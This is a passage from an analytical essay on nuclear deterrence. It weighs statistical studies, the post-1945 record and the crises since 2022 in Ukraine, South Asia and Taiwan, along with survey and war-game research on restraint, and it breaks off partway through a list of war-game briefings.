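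They also see a danger in small arsenals. The Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime. But if war had broken out anyway, the United States would have had an urgent reason to attack that force, because it was dangerous but still weak enough to destroy. They apply the same reasoning to China's old minimum deterrent.

The evidence on submarines is strong, but it does not show that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. Following submarines in peacetime is much easier than sinking all of them within minutes during a missile attack on land targets. Soviet leaders may also have worried more than they needed to, as military planners often do. The older explanation still accounts for part of the rivalry. When the Air Force asked McNamara for thousands more missiles than he thought useful, it was probably not relying on a careful estimate of how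 many Soviet submarines would survive.

### Rivalry without great-power war

Jervis's defenders reply that the rivalry continued but the great powers did not fight. The critics accept this, and according to *Just Like Yesterday?*, they acknowledge in all four books that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. The economist Jacob Viner had suggested in November 1945 that the prospect of nuclear retaliation might make leaders "determined to avoid war".

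The reviewer points out that the concession is awkward for the critics, because if better sensors and more accurate missiles can make victory possible again, they should also make war more likely. The reviewer resolves this by stressing a factor both camps accept, the fear that a conventional war would get out of control. Schram also uses this fear to explain why there have been almost no large wars between nuclear powers.

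That fear doesn't require perfect MAD. An American president who expected to lose ten cities instead of a hundred would still have had strong reason to keep American and Soviet troops from shooting at each other in Germany. The archives therefore weaken the claim that MAD calms rivalry much more than the claim that it prevents great-power war. They also suggest that MAD was never as solid as people sometimes remember, so the forces of the 1970s are a poor benchmark for deciding whether it ended in the 1990s.

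The critics' explanations fit some nuclear powers better than others. A country that has promised to protect distant allies has a reason to seek nuclear superiority that a country defending only itself does not. This may be why France and Britain never pursued counterforce weapons on anything like the superpowers' scale.

### Counting wars between nuclear powers

Most statistical studies of nuclear weapons and war use data on pairs of countries. Each row describes one pair in one year and records whether each country had nuclear weapons and whether the two fought.

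Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, reported that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both countries have nuclear weapons. When only one has them, disputes and wars become more likely. He also found support for the stability-instability paradox, since nuclear pairs seemed to take more risks in smaller disputes. The counts behind the result on war come from Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*:

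| | Pair-years with a war | Pair-years without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries nuclear | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

A standard statistical model cannot give a usable estimate of how much nuclear weapons change the odds of war if one group has no wars at all. The best-fitting answer is then that nuclear weapons make war infinitely unlikely, and a computer searching for it can stop at an arbitrary, enormous figure. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. In an article about their re-analysis, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute this figure to a computational error, which they could find because the journal had required the original author to deposit his data and code.

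Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. This does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect, because the data include too few nuclear pair-years to tell. The other pairs fought 62 wars, or about one every 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, the 805 nuclear pair-years would have produced about 0.11 wars, so there was a 90 percent chance of seeing none even if the weapons did nothing.

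The average pair of countries is a poor comparison, however, because it includes countries such as Bolivia and Nepal that have nothing to fight about. If the nuclear powers, without their weapons, would have fought 20 times as often as the average pair, we would expect about 2.2 wars, and the chance of seeing none falls to 11 percent. The result depends on how often the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought without nuclear weapons, which the data do not show.

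Small decisions by researchers can reverse the result. One common correction for the zero adds half a case to each of the four cells in the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that this makes war look more common among nuclear pairs. Half a war in 806 pair-years is about 4.5 times the rate for other pairs. The Correlates of War project, a widely used dataset, counts the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil as a war. Including it would give one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate for other pairs.

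### Smaller and indirect wars

Small clashes are more common than wars, so researchers have more data for testing the stability-instability paradox. Bell and Miller found little evidence for it after accounting for how often each pair of countries had fought before getting nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought three wars before either had them, so a study that ignored those wars could mistake a continuing conflict for an effect of the weapons.

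Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between nuclear states and countries without nuclear weapons. They think nuclear states expand their interests and get into disputes with countries they have not fought before. In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, Kyungwon Suh argues that this finding depends on including every possible pair of countries and treating very different pairs as comparable. When he used other methods, the effect was much less robust.

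In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflicts, such as wars in which rivals back opposing sides. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight in this way. This fits the history of the Cold War, though the United States and the Soviet Union had global ambitions and might have backed opposing sides in other countries' wars even without nuclear weapons.

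*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) uses a mathematical model and a new dataset to compare nuclear powers, because the paradox depends on secure arsenals. The model predicts that conventional war becomes far less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. This supports the American strategists who would rather leave China uncertain about the nuclear balance, though doing so would make crises more dangerous.

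### Does superiority win crises?

If Jervis was right, a larger arsenal should not help a government in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, tested this in *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his book on nuclear superiority. He found that the state with superiority was "over ten times more likely" to achieve its basic goals. His explanation resembles Powell's formula for resolve, in which a government that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run greater risks. Kroenig (2013) saw his work as combining two older explanations of who wins nuclear crises, the size of the arsenals and the willingness to run risks.

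The data on nuclear crises are thin. According to South Asian Voices, a website on South Asian security, Kroenig used 52 observations from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, four of them in South Asia. Each crisis appears at least twice, once from each side. When one side wins, the other usually loses, so the 52 observations contain much less information than 52 separate crises would.

Higgins and several colleagues re-analysed the data in *Survivability not Superiority* and found that the result depended heavily on how researchers coded the cases and which model they chose. They found too little evidence to link superiority to success, but a secure second-strike capability was consistently associated with winning. This is closer to Jervis's view, though the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. The two advantages are hard to separate because the United States had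 both a much larger arsenal and a more survivable one in the Berlin and Cuban crises.

Kroenig also has to explain why the difference between two terrible outcomes would matter to a president. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Charles Glaser said that Kroenig had not answered the long-standing argument that superiority means little under MAD. Kroenig measures superiority by warheads launched, cities devastated and people killed. Glaser's objection is strongest when both sides' losses would be huge, since no government would accept a war merely because the enemy would lose even more cities. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) cite John F. Kennedy as evidence, since they think he concluded during the Cuban crisis that his large nuclear lead was of no use.

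In the same journal issue as Kroenig's original study, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann asked more broadly whether nuclear weapons help states make successful threats. They examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded some change from the target, such as giving up territory. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. They think such threats work when the challenger could seize what it wants, or could punish the target with few bad consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons are bad for both purposes. According to a summary by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, they conclude in their later book that nuclear weapons are useful mainly for deterrence and self-defence.

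The two studies, discussed side by side on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, contradict each other less than they seem to. Kroenig studied crises between nuclear powers, while most of the countries threatened in the other study had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority could therefore help a little against another nuclear power, even if having a nuclear arsenal adds little to threats against countries without one.

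*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) gives a deeper reason for the disagreements, which is that the crises themselves differ. Leaders have strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first in some crises and almost none in others, and they vary in how well they control events. An average across all of these crises therefore depends on which cases a study includes.

### Crises that never happened

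A dataset of crises also leaves out every dispute that states settled or abandoned before it became a crisis. Suppose Northland has nuclear superiority over Southland, and the two have 100 disputes. In 80 of them, Southland gives way quietly because it fears Northland's weapons. The other 20 become crises because Southland cares about them intensely, and Northland wins only five. Northland gets what it wants in 85 of the 100 disputes, but someone who studies only the crises will find a success rate of 25 percent.

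The distortion can also exaggerate the effect of nuclear weapons. If Northland starts crises only when it expects to win, its record will look excellent even if its weapons added nothing. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this selection and found that their result held, but such corrections depend on knowing why governments choose to make threats.

Melanie Sisson's *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice*, published by Brookings in September 2026, examines whether different American nuclear strategies coincided with few or many nuclear crises. This comparison is more relevant to presidential guidance than a count of warheads. But presidents choose strategies in response to the dangers they see, so a strategy adopted in a tense period would coincide with many crises even if it caused none. The United States has also had only a handful of distinct strategies since 1945, so it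 would be hard to separate a strategy's effect from everything else happening at the time.

### What eighty quiet years can tell us

No great powers have fought a nuclear war in the eighty or so years since 1945. If the chance of such a war were the same every year, p, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be

(1 − p)^80

| Annual chance of a great-power nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 30 years |
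|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 14% |
| 1% | 45% | 26% |
| 2% | 20% | 45% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 68% |

The record of years without nuclear war rules out only annual risks above about 3.7 percent, by the usual statistical standard of rejecting any explanation that gives the evidence less than a 5 percent chance. It is consistent with both a risk close to zero and one that would make nuclear war more likely than not within a lifetime. If the count starts in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers clearly had MAD, the limit rises to almost 5 percent. The record is also biased, because a large enough war would have left few people alive to study it.

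Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists several, including the Cuban crisis, which Kennedy guessed had a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. Averaged over 80 years, his guess implies a risk of about 0.4 percent a year from that crisis alone, though others in the White House may have given much lower odds. Bunn also stresses that small risks accumulate. An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to almost 10 percent over a century.

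The absence of any great-power war, nuclear or conventional, gives slightly stronger evidence because such wars used to be more common. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller doubted that the peace since 1945 was unusual. Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, replies that Braumoeller's own model, which assumes a constant risk of major war, gives only a 21 percent chance of such a long peace. Someone who initially thought a constant risk and a durable peace equally likely, and that a durable peace would produce this record 90 percent of the time, should become about 81 percent confident in the durable peace.

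*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that from 1823 to 2003, both the sizes of wars between states and the gaps between them fit a simple random process with a constant rate. Aaron Clauset, who developed this analysis, calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. His data include all wars between states, most of which involved no nuclear power, so they are a weak test of whether nuclear weapons restrain the few countries that have them.

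### Other reasons for the peace

Even if the long peace is real, nuclear weapons may not be the cause. In the Cato Unbound debate *The Perils of Nuclear Peace* (2011), Erik Gartzke argued that modern states fight less because trade is now often more profitable than plunder. Other contributors discussed democracy and international peacekeeping, and Andrew Mack thought several of these causes could be at work. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) reaches a similar view from a mathematical model in which countries cannot form a stable set of alliances based on military strength and nuclear weapons alone. Something else, such as trade, has to explain why many countries without nuclear weapons also live in relative peace.

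Bell and Miller, like Gavin, mention the cost of conventional war, and they add that most nuclear powers are far from one another.

These explanations fit some pairs of countries better than others. Trade and democracy may explain why France and Germany stopped fighting, but the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and the Soviet Union was not a democracy. Distance explains little, because their armies faced each other in Germany for more than forty years. The memory of the Second World War probably made both more cautious, but the memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second. Nuclear weapons are therefore a more convincing explanation for the American-Soviet peace than for most others. For the United States and China the causes are harder to separate, because they trade heavily, an ocean lies between them and both have nuclear weapons.

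### After the 1990s

The statistical studies provide almost no evidence about whether MAD weakened after PDD-60. The datasets of Kroenig and of Sechser and Fuhrmann end in 2001, four years after Clinton signed the directive, and the series on war sizes ends in 2003. That series shows no clear break even in 1945, when nuclear weapons appeared, so a much smaller change in 1997 would hardly show up in it.

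Longer datasets would not help much in showing whether the risk has changed. Suppose the annual chance of a great-power nuclear war was 0.5 percent until 1997 and then doubled to 1 percent. The chance of no such war in the 29 years since would have fallen only from 86 percent to 75 percent. Even if the annual risk had risen fivefold, to 2.5 percent, the chance of no war would still have been 48 percent.

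Crises are more common than nuclear wars, but their number is a weak measure of deterrence because it also depends on how many reasons leaders have to confront each other. American and Russian leaders had fewer reasons in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had collapsed, its army had left Central Europe and Russia needed Western money. A decline in crises in those years, or a later rise, would therefore be poor evidence that the strength of nuclear deterrence had changed.

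Archives may eventually be more useful than statistics, because they can contain evidence of what leaders feared. If Russian officials lost confidence after 1997 in their ability to retaliate, they probably wrote about it in papers that are still secret, as is the US directive PDD-60. Historians can read some Soviet files from the 1970s and 1980s mainly because the Soviet state collapsed, and the Russian and Chinese governments are unlikely to open their files soon.

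## Wars and crises since 2022

Much of what governments have done in the wars and crises since 2022 is public, unlike the files in Moscow and Beijing. The public record includes the threats leaders made, the weapons they sent and the targets they left alone. The table compares four cases with the predictions of MAD and the stability-instability paradox.

| Case | If MAD restrains | If the paradox holds | What happened |
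|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia and NATO do not fight each other | Russia feels free to invade a neighbour, and NATO countries feel free to arm it | Russia invaded, and NATO countries sent weapons but stayed out of the fighting |
| Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025 | Russia need not panic, because it can still retaliate against the United States | No clear prediction, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons | Russia replied with conventional weapons |
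| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | No nuclear use, and pressure to stop early | Limited fighting | Four days of air, missile and drone attacks |
| Taiwan, since 2022 | The United States and China do not fight | China applies more pressure short of war | Larger Chinese drills, and no shots between the two countries |

Most of the predictions came true, but this supports MAD less than it seems to, because governments also hold back when they have little at stake or their armies are too weak.

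### What Russia's threats achieved

When Putin invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's strategic nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime" and cited Western economic measures as a reason, although Russian doctrine did not treat sanctions as grounds for a nuclear threat.

Russia's nuclear threats did not stop the sanctions and only slowed the supply of weapons, according to Minic's *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (2025), which is based largely on Russian military writing. NATO stayed out of the fighting, but Washington had already said it would not intervene. *Russia's Catch-all Nuclear Rhetoric in Its War against Ukraine* (2022), published by the German research institute SWP, reached a similar conclusion about the first seven months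 of the war, though it gave the threats more credit for preventing intervention.

If nuclear weapons kept NATO out of the war in Ukraine, they did so mainly because Russia had them, and Russian speeches about them added little. Joe Biden gave a similar reason for staying out in March 2022, when he said that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

### The alarm of autumn 2022

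The danger of nuclear use seemed greatest in autumn 2022. Ukraine had retaken much of the Kharkiv region and was pressing on Kherson. On 21 September Putin said he would use all available means to defend Russia's territory, and nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Kühn (2026) writes in *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* that US intelligence put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use at "fifty percent or higher". According to some press accounts, this figure applied only if Russian lines in the south collapsed.

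In October 2022 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, asked his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, what would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Gerasimov gave three conditions: a threat to the regime, an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic battlefield losses. Milley assured him none of these would happen. Minic thinks the third was probably a bluff meant to make Washington restrain Kyiv, because Russia had the reserves to recover from such losses.

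Russia called up about 300,000 reservists and withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022, but used no nuclear weapons. Plausible reasons include that Ukrainian troops were too spread out for one small warhead to change the war, that American officials had privately and publicly threatened catastrophic consequences, and that Xi Jinping spoke out against nuclear threats. Kühn's *The Fall Crisis of 2022* tests the main theories of why governments refrain from using nuclear weapons and proposes a model that combines several causes.

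MAD does not easily explain Russia's nuclear restraint in Ukraine, because Ukraine could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and the United States had not promised to do so on its behalf. Chatham House quotes prominent Russian commentators who were "99 per cent" confident that Washington would not answer a small nuclear strike in kind. If Putin agreed with them, MAD may even have made such a strike look safer, since an American president would also fear escalation. In that case, something else must have held him back, such as the prospect of American conventional attacks.

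A limited strike might also have failed. Between 2022 and 2024, Ukraine's defences stopped around 83 percent of Russian missiles on an average day, according to figures that Minic cites. At that rate, a single nuclear missile would have about a one in six chance of getting through, and Russia would have to fire 13 to have a 90 percent chance that at least one did. An attack of that size would hardly look limited. Russia could choose an undefended target or a faster missile, so the defences make a limited strike harder but not impossible.

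### Lines that moved

NATO countries gave Ukraine more powerful weapons in stages. In June 2022 the United States supplied rocket launchers with a range of about 80 kilometres, after Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia. Russian officials warned against several later steps.

| Western step | Russian warning | What Russia did next |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, January 2023 | Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, said that a nuclear power's defeat in a conventional war could trigger a nuclear one | Announced in March that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus |
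| F-16 fighters, approved August 2023 | Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov called them a threat in the nuclear sphere | Kept its attacks to Ukraine |
| American missiles with a 300-kilometre range fired into Russia, November 2024 | The foreign ministry had called longer-range weapons a "red line" in 2022 | Issued its looser nuclear doctrine and fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead |

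The sequence looks like Schelling's slippery slope. Biden's officials took a step, watched the reaction and then took another. Supporters of Ukraine think they moved far too slowly, and a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, blames the West's "crippling fear of escalation".

Fear was only one cause of the delay. Western stocks were limited, Ukrainian pilots needed training, and domestic disputes in Congress held up a large aid package for about six months. In 2026 Donald Trump rejected new sanctions on Russia. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that SpaceX also intermittently throttled Starshield, a satellite service that Ukraine uses to launch drones. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this comes from fear of nuclear war and how much from Trump's wish for a deal with Putin.

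Medvedev was still making threats in late 2026. On 23 November he wrote in a Russian law journal that NATO and Ukraine had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). He added that Russia weighs whether its response would be proportionate. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, notes that he saw no "direct necessity" for nuclear use so far. If Russia's enemies have met its published conditions several times without a nuclear reply, those conditions are a poor guide to what Putin would do. On 2 December Medvedev said that Russia could strike three European countries without an American response, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. This threat plays on doubts about whether the United States would keep its promises to defend its allies.

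### Russia's restraint towards NATO

Russia has also held back. Weapons that reach Ukraine through Poland and Romania have killed many Russian soldiers, yet Russia has not openly attacked the depots and railways in those two countries. European governments do, however, blame Russia for sabotage, and Russian drones have repeatedly entered NATO airspace.

About 20 drones flew into Poland one night in September 2025, and a Council on Foreign Relations analysis took the number as a sign that Russia was probing NATO's reaction. In May 2026 a drone struck an apartment block in Romania, but Russia did not claim the strike. The Small Wars Journal reports that Romania expelled the Russian consul in Constanța, while NATO's secretary general promised solidarity without invoking collective defence. In July a missile crashed in Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. UnHerd (2026) argues that Putin does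 not want a wider war with NATO but gains from making "semi-conflict" seem normal.

The paradox predicts this sort of low-level pressure. But some of the drones may have gone astray, since Russia often bombs Ukrainian ports just across the Danube from Romania. Polish and Lithuanian officials warned in the summer of 2026 that Russia might attack their countries with captured Ukrainian drones and blame Kyiv. Open Nuclear Network (2026), a research group in Vienna, found no confirmation that Russia was aiming such drones at NATO territory.

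The Belfer Center (2026) considers two more dangerous possibilities, that Russia might seize a small piece of NATO territory or that it might launch a large offensive to cut the Baltic states off from Poland. A small seizure would test the paradox directly, because NATO's leaders would have to decide whether a few villages were worth a war with a nuclear power.

### MAD, low stakes or weak armies

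NATO's air forces were far stronger than Russia's, and by April 2022 the Russian army had retreated from Kyiv, so conventional weakness cannot explain why NATO refused to fight.

Low stakes better explain why the United States did not fight for Ukraine, with which it had no defense treaty and little trade. It had no defense treaty with Kuwait either, but it fought Iraq to free Kuwait in 1991. In 2026 Trump seized Venezuela's president and went to war with Iran. Iraq, Venezuela and Iran had no nuclear weapons, which suggests that Russia's arsenal mattered. But Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan against China, which also has nuclear weapons. His aides quickly played those remarks down, and China's arsenal was much smaller than Russia's, but he evidently thought Taiwan was worth more risk than Ukraine.

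Russia's nuclear weapons were probably necessary to keep NATO out of the war in Ukraine. Without them, a no-fly zone would have been a serious option. But as in the Cold War, a nuclear threat short of MAD might have been enough to deter NATO, so the war provides little evidence about whether Russia could still destroy the United States as a functioning society.

The causes of Russia's own restraint are harder to separate. Its army was struggling against Ukraine and would have had good reason to avoid NATO's conventional forces even if NATO had no nuclear weapons.

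One war cannot settle whether MAD restrains NATO, because the rival explanations predict almost the same behaviour. Suppose an undecided observer thinks that NATO would stay out 95 percent of the time if MAD restrains it, and 80 percent of the time if only low stakes do. After seeing NATO stay out, the observer should raise their confidence in MAD from 50 percent to just 54. Ten independent cases would raise it to about 85 percent, but there have not been ten, and they would not be independent because leaders learn from earlier crises. The causes can also work together, and nobody can observe the same war with a Russia that has no nuclear weapons.

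### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had brought into the country and launched from trucks. The operation took a year and a half to prepare and targeted four bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Estimates of the damage vary:

- Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. President Zelensky claimed damage to 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*.
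- US officials believed that Ukraine had destroyed around 10 aircraft.
- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported 15 losses confirmed by satellite images and up to 23 from drone footage.
- Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counted seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and a cargo plane.

Liang's count is the most useful because it separates the aircraft by type. Only the seven Tu-95MS bombers belong to the force that can strike the United States, and they were about 13 percent of the 52 that Russia was thought to have in service. The drones did not hit Russia's submarines or mobile land missiles.

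Russia called the attack terrorism, held scheduled talks with Ukraine in Istanbul the next day and fired a large wave of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities later that week. Putin could have cited the 2024 doctrine's clause on attacks that disrupt a nuclear response, but the raid did not come close to preventing one.

Who attacked probably mattered as much as the damage, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Russian generals might have seen the start of a first strike. Ukraine's attacks still carry some of that risk, because Western intelligence, Minic thinks, helped Ukraine hit Russian bombers and warships during the war. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* reports that the White House had no advance notice of the June raid, but Moscow had to decide whether to believe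 that.

The raid is good evidence that cheap conventional weapons can destroy aircraft parked in the open. Drones this small could not break open a missile silo or find a submarine at sea, but they could damage missile trucks at their bases, submarines in port and warning radars. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a Russian radar built to detect ballistic missiles. Between nuclear powers, attacks on radars could be more dangerous than the loss of a few bombers, because a government that cannot detect an attack may assume one is under way.

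American commanders also see drones as a threat to their own bases. Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that a Pentagon council had endorsed Strategic Command's new requirements for dealing with the threat. That month, Liang reports, waves of unidentified drones flew for about a week over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to three squadrons of B-52 bombers.

### India and Pakistan

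The fighting in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, is a useful comparison. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist camps, some of them in Pakistan's heartland. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, both sides sent drones, and by 10 May each was attacking the other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that day, with American involvement.

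The paradox fits this conflict well, since India and Pakistan evidently both thought they could fight a limited war. MAD may have helped to end the fighting, but so may American pressure and the fact that both sides could already claim success. One of the bases India hit is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so limited attacks can come near nuclear command even when the attacker does not intend to threaten it.

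The case of India and Pakistan is only a rough guide to a war between the United States and China. India and Pakistan each have about a tenth as many warheads as Russia deploys, and their missiles could reach each other's territory within minutes. They had also fought wars before either had nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan and the language of stability

Washington and Beijing have not exchanged fire over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding seas and cut off several military talks. The Pentagon postponed a routine Minuteman missile test so that Beijing would not misread it. It had also postponed a Minuteman test in March, after Putin ordered a nuclear alert. These postponements are limited but direct evidence that nuclear danger affects American behaviour in a crisis.

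China has held more large drills since then while expanding its nuclear force. This fits the paradox, but China's navy grew in the same years, and Beijing had political reasons for the drills, including its hostility to Taiwan's government. China also refrained from invading Taiwan for decades when its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack was doubtful. The difficulty of landing an army and the strength of American conventional forces explain that restraint better than MAD does.

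In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to describe their relationship as one of "strategic stability". Arms control experts normally use the term for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons, but the two governments use it more loosely. In March Colby described it as a state in which "we can trade and have respectful relations", in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Elbridge Colby*. He also said that American forces must be able to deny aggression along the first island chain, the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Xi speaks of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Neither government is accepting mutual vulnerability by using the term, and earlier American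 talk of strategic stability didn't accept it either. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They barely discussed Taiwan in Washington, while Chinese drills and political pressure continued (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*). In Shenzhen, by the Chinese account, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence (Outlook India, 2026, *Trump Xi Taiwan*). This is long-standing American wording, but Beijing wants Washington to say that it opposes independence. The peace declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day did not mention Taiwan or Ukraine (Xinhua, 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*).

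The calm between Washington and Beijing may be due more to trade than to nuclear weapons. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expects new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal to test that calm. Neither government has had to decide whether to fire on the other's ships during a blockade of Taiwan, the choice that would reveal most about MAD.

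## What surveys, war games and simulations show

Washington and Beijing have not yet faced that choice over Taiwan, but researchers can describe a similar crisis to volunteers and ask what they would do. They can also change one fact at a time, such as how many soldiers would die, which is impossible in a real war. Because MAD is a claim about the fear of retaliation, an experiment tests it only if the enemy in the story can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and in several of the best-known experiments it cannot.

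### Bombing a country that cannot reply

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans have a nuclear taboo, a feeling that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the advantage. It found only a weak aversion, and support for a strike depended mostly on its military usefulness.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave Americans a modern version of the choice Harry Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, the United States is at war with Iran, and the president can either send in ground troops, losing 20,000 of them, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 percent approved of the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost as many approved when it would kill two million, Sagan said in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017).

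These answers change with the wording of the questions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that support fell when they reminded people of the rules against attacking civilians. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes online experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario. The researchers concluded that there is "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war", and that much depends on the context and the person deciding.

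Foreign opinion may not restrain a president much either. In 1950, American officials predicted that people in other countries, especially in Western Europe, would be much quicker than Americans to doubt that a nuclear war was just. Schwartz (2024) tested that idea in the United States and India and found that people were no less supportive when an allied or partner country did the bombing. In his summary for Lawfare, he reports that 37 to 54 percent supported nuclear use against targets without nuclear weapons, even when a foreign country launched the attack.

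The chance of retaliation (r in the game theory) is zero in all these scenarios, so MAD does not predict restraint. Washington Monthly quotes one of the researchers behind the Iran study warning against applying it directly to North Korea, which could hit back. The surveys bear on MAD indirectly, because if moral feeling is as weak as they suggest, something else has to explain much of the restraint between nuclear powers, and fear of retaliation is the obvious candidate.

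### When the enemy has nuclear weapons too

Support for nuclear strikes is lower when the enemy also has nuclear weapons. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko surveyed people in the United States, Japan and South Korea and found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in scenarios where North Korea had used nuclear weapons first. Lauren Sukin found little support among Americans and South Koreans for using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea.

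Comparing these results with the Iran surveys is risky, because the scenarios differ in many ways besides retaliation. A better test changes only the risk of retaliation. The War Prevention Initiative, a peace organisation, summarises survey experiments in which an explicit risk of retaliation made people less likely to support a nuclear strike. Vivid descriptions of a nuclear weapon's effects on a city also lowered support. Respondents were more willing to back a strike if the president made the decision than if they had to make it themselves.

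Russian opinion matters more for Europe. Smetana and Onderco asked a representative sample of Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO in the Baltics in which Moscow considers a limited nuclear strike to make NATO stop. An overwhelming majority would rather risk defeat than approve even a demonstration explosion. Smetana and Onderco repeated the survey after the invasion of Ukraine, and the Peace Research Center Prague reports that support for nuclear use had stayed stable despite years of official threats.

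Fear of retaliation may not be the main reason, though. In *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, the published version of the first study, respondents worried most about civilian casualties and the suffering of victims, and they had similar worries about conventional strikes. But people may prefer to give humane reasons rather than admit fear, and some Russians may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

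Americans are divided about using nuclear weapons to defend allies. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll about defending allies against Russia, about four in ten Republicans and Democrats, and three in ten Independents, supported using nuclear weapons. Many of those Democrats and Independents would support it only if Russia used them first. This division among voters reflects the credibility problem that Healey described, since their president would have to keep the promise to defend allies.

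### Officials and experts in war games

Members of the public do not decide whether to launch, so some researchers study people who have advised governments. The political scientist Reid Pauly used declassified records of American war games from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. He found that the officials and strategists who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none, which fear of retaliation cannot fully explain. The players seem to have been more cautious than the respondents in the Iran surveys, though they were arguing in front of colleagues, while the respondents answered a questionnaire alone.

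*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a critique of this line of research, argues that these studies sort reasons for restraint too crudely into rational and moral ones and merge two different rational reasons, cost and credibility. A player's restraint is evidence for MAD if it comes from fear that a strike would bring disaster, but not if the player holds back because nobody would believe the threat.

The Cold War games also changed from one session to the next, so Pauly could not test statistically what caused the restraint. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, solved this by running the same game many times, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute over territory with an equally strong rival, first in a mild crisis and then in a more intense one. The researchers randomly gave teams one of four briefings:

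- the team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and its own system had a weakness;
- it could hack the enemy's system, and its own was secure;
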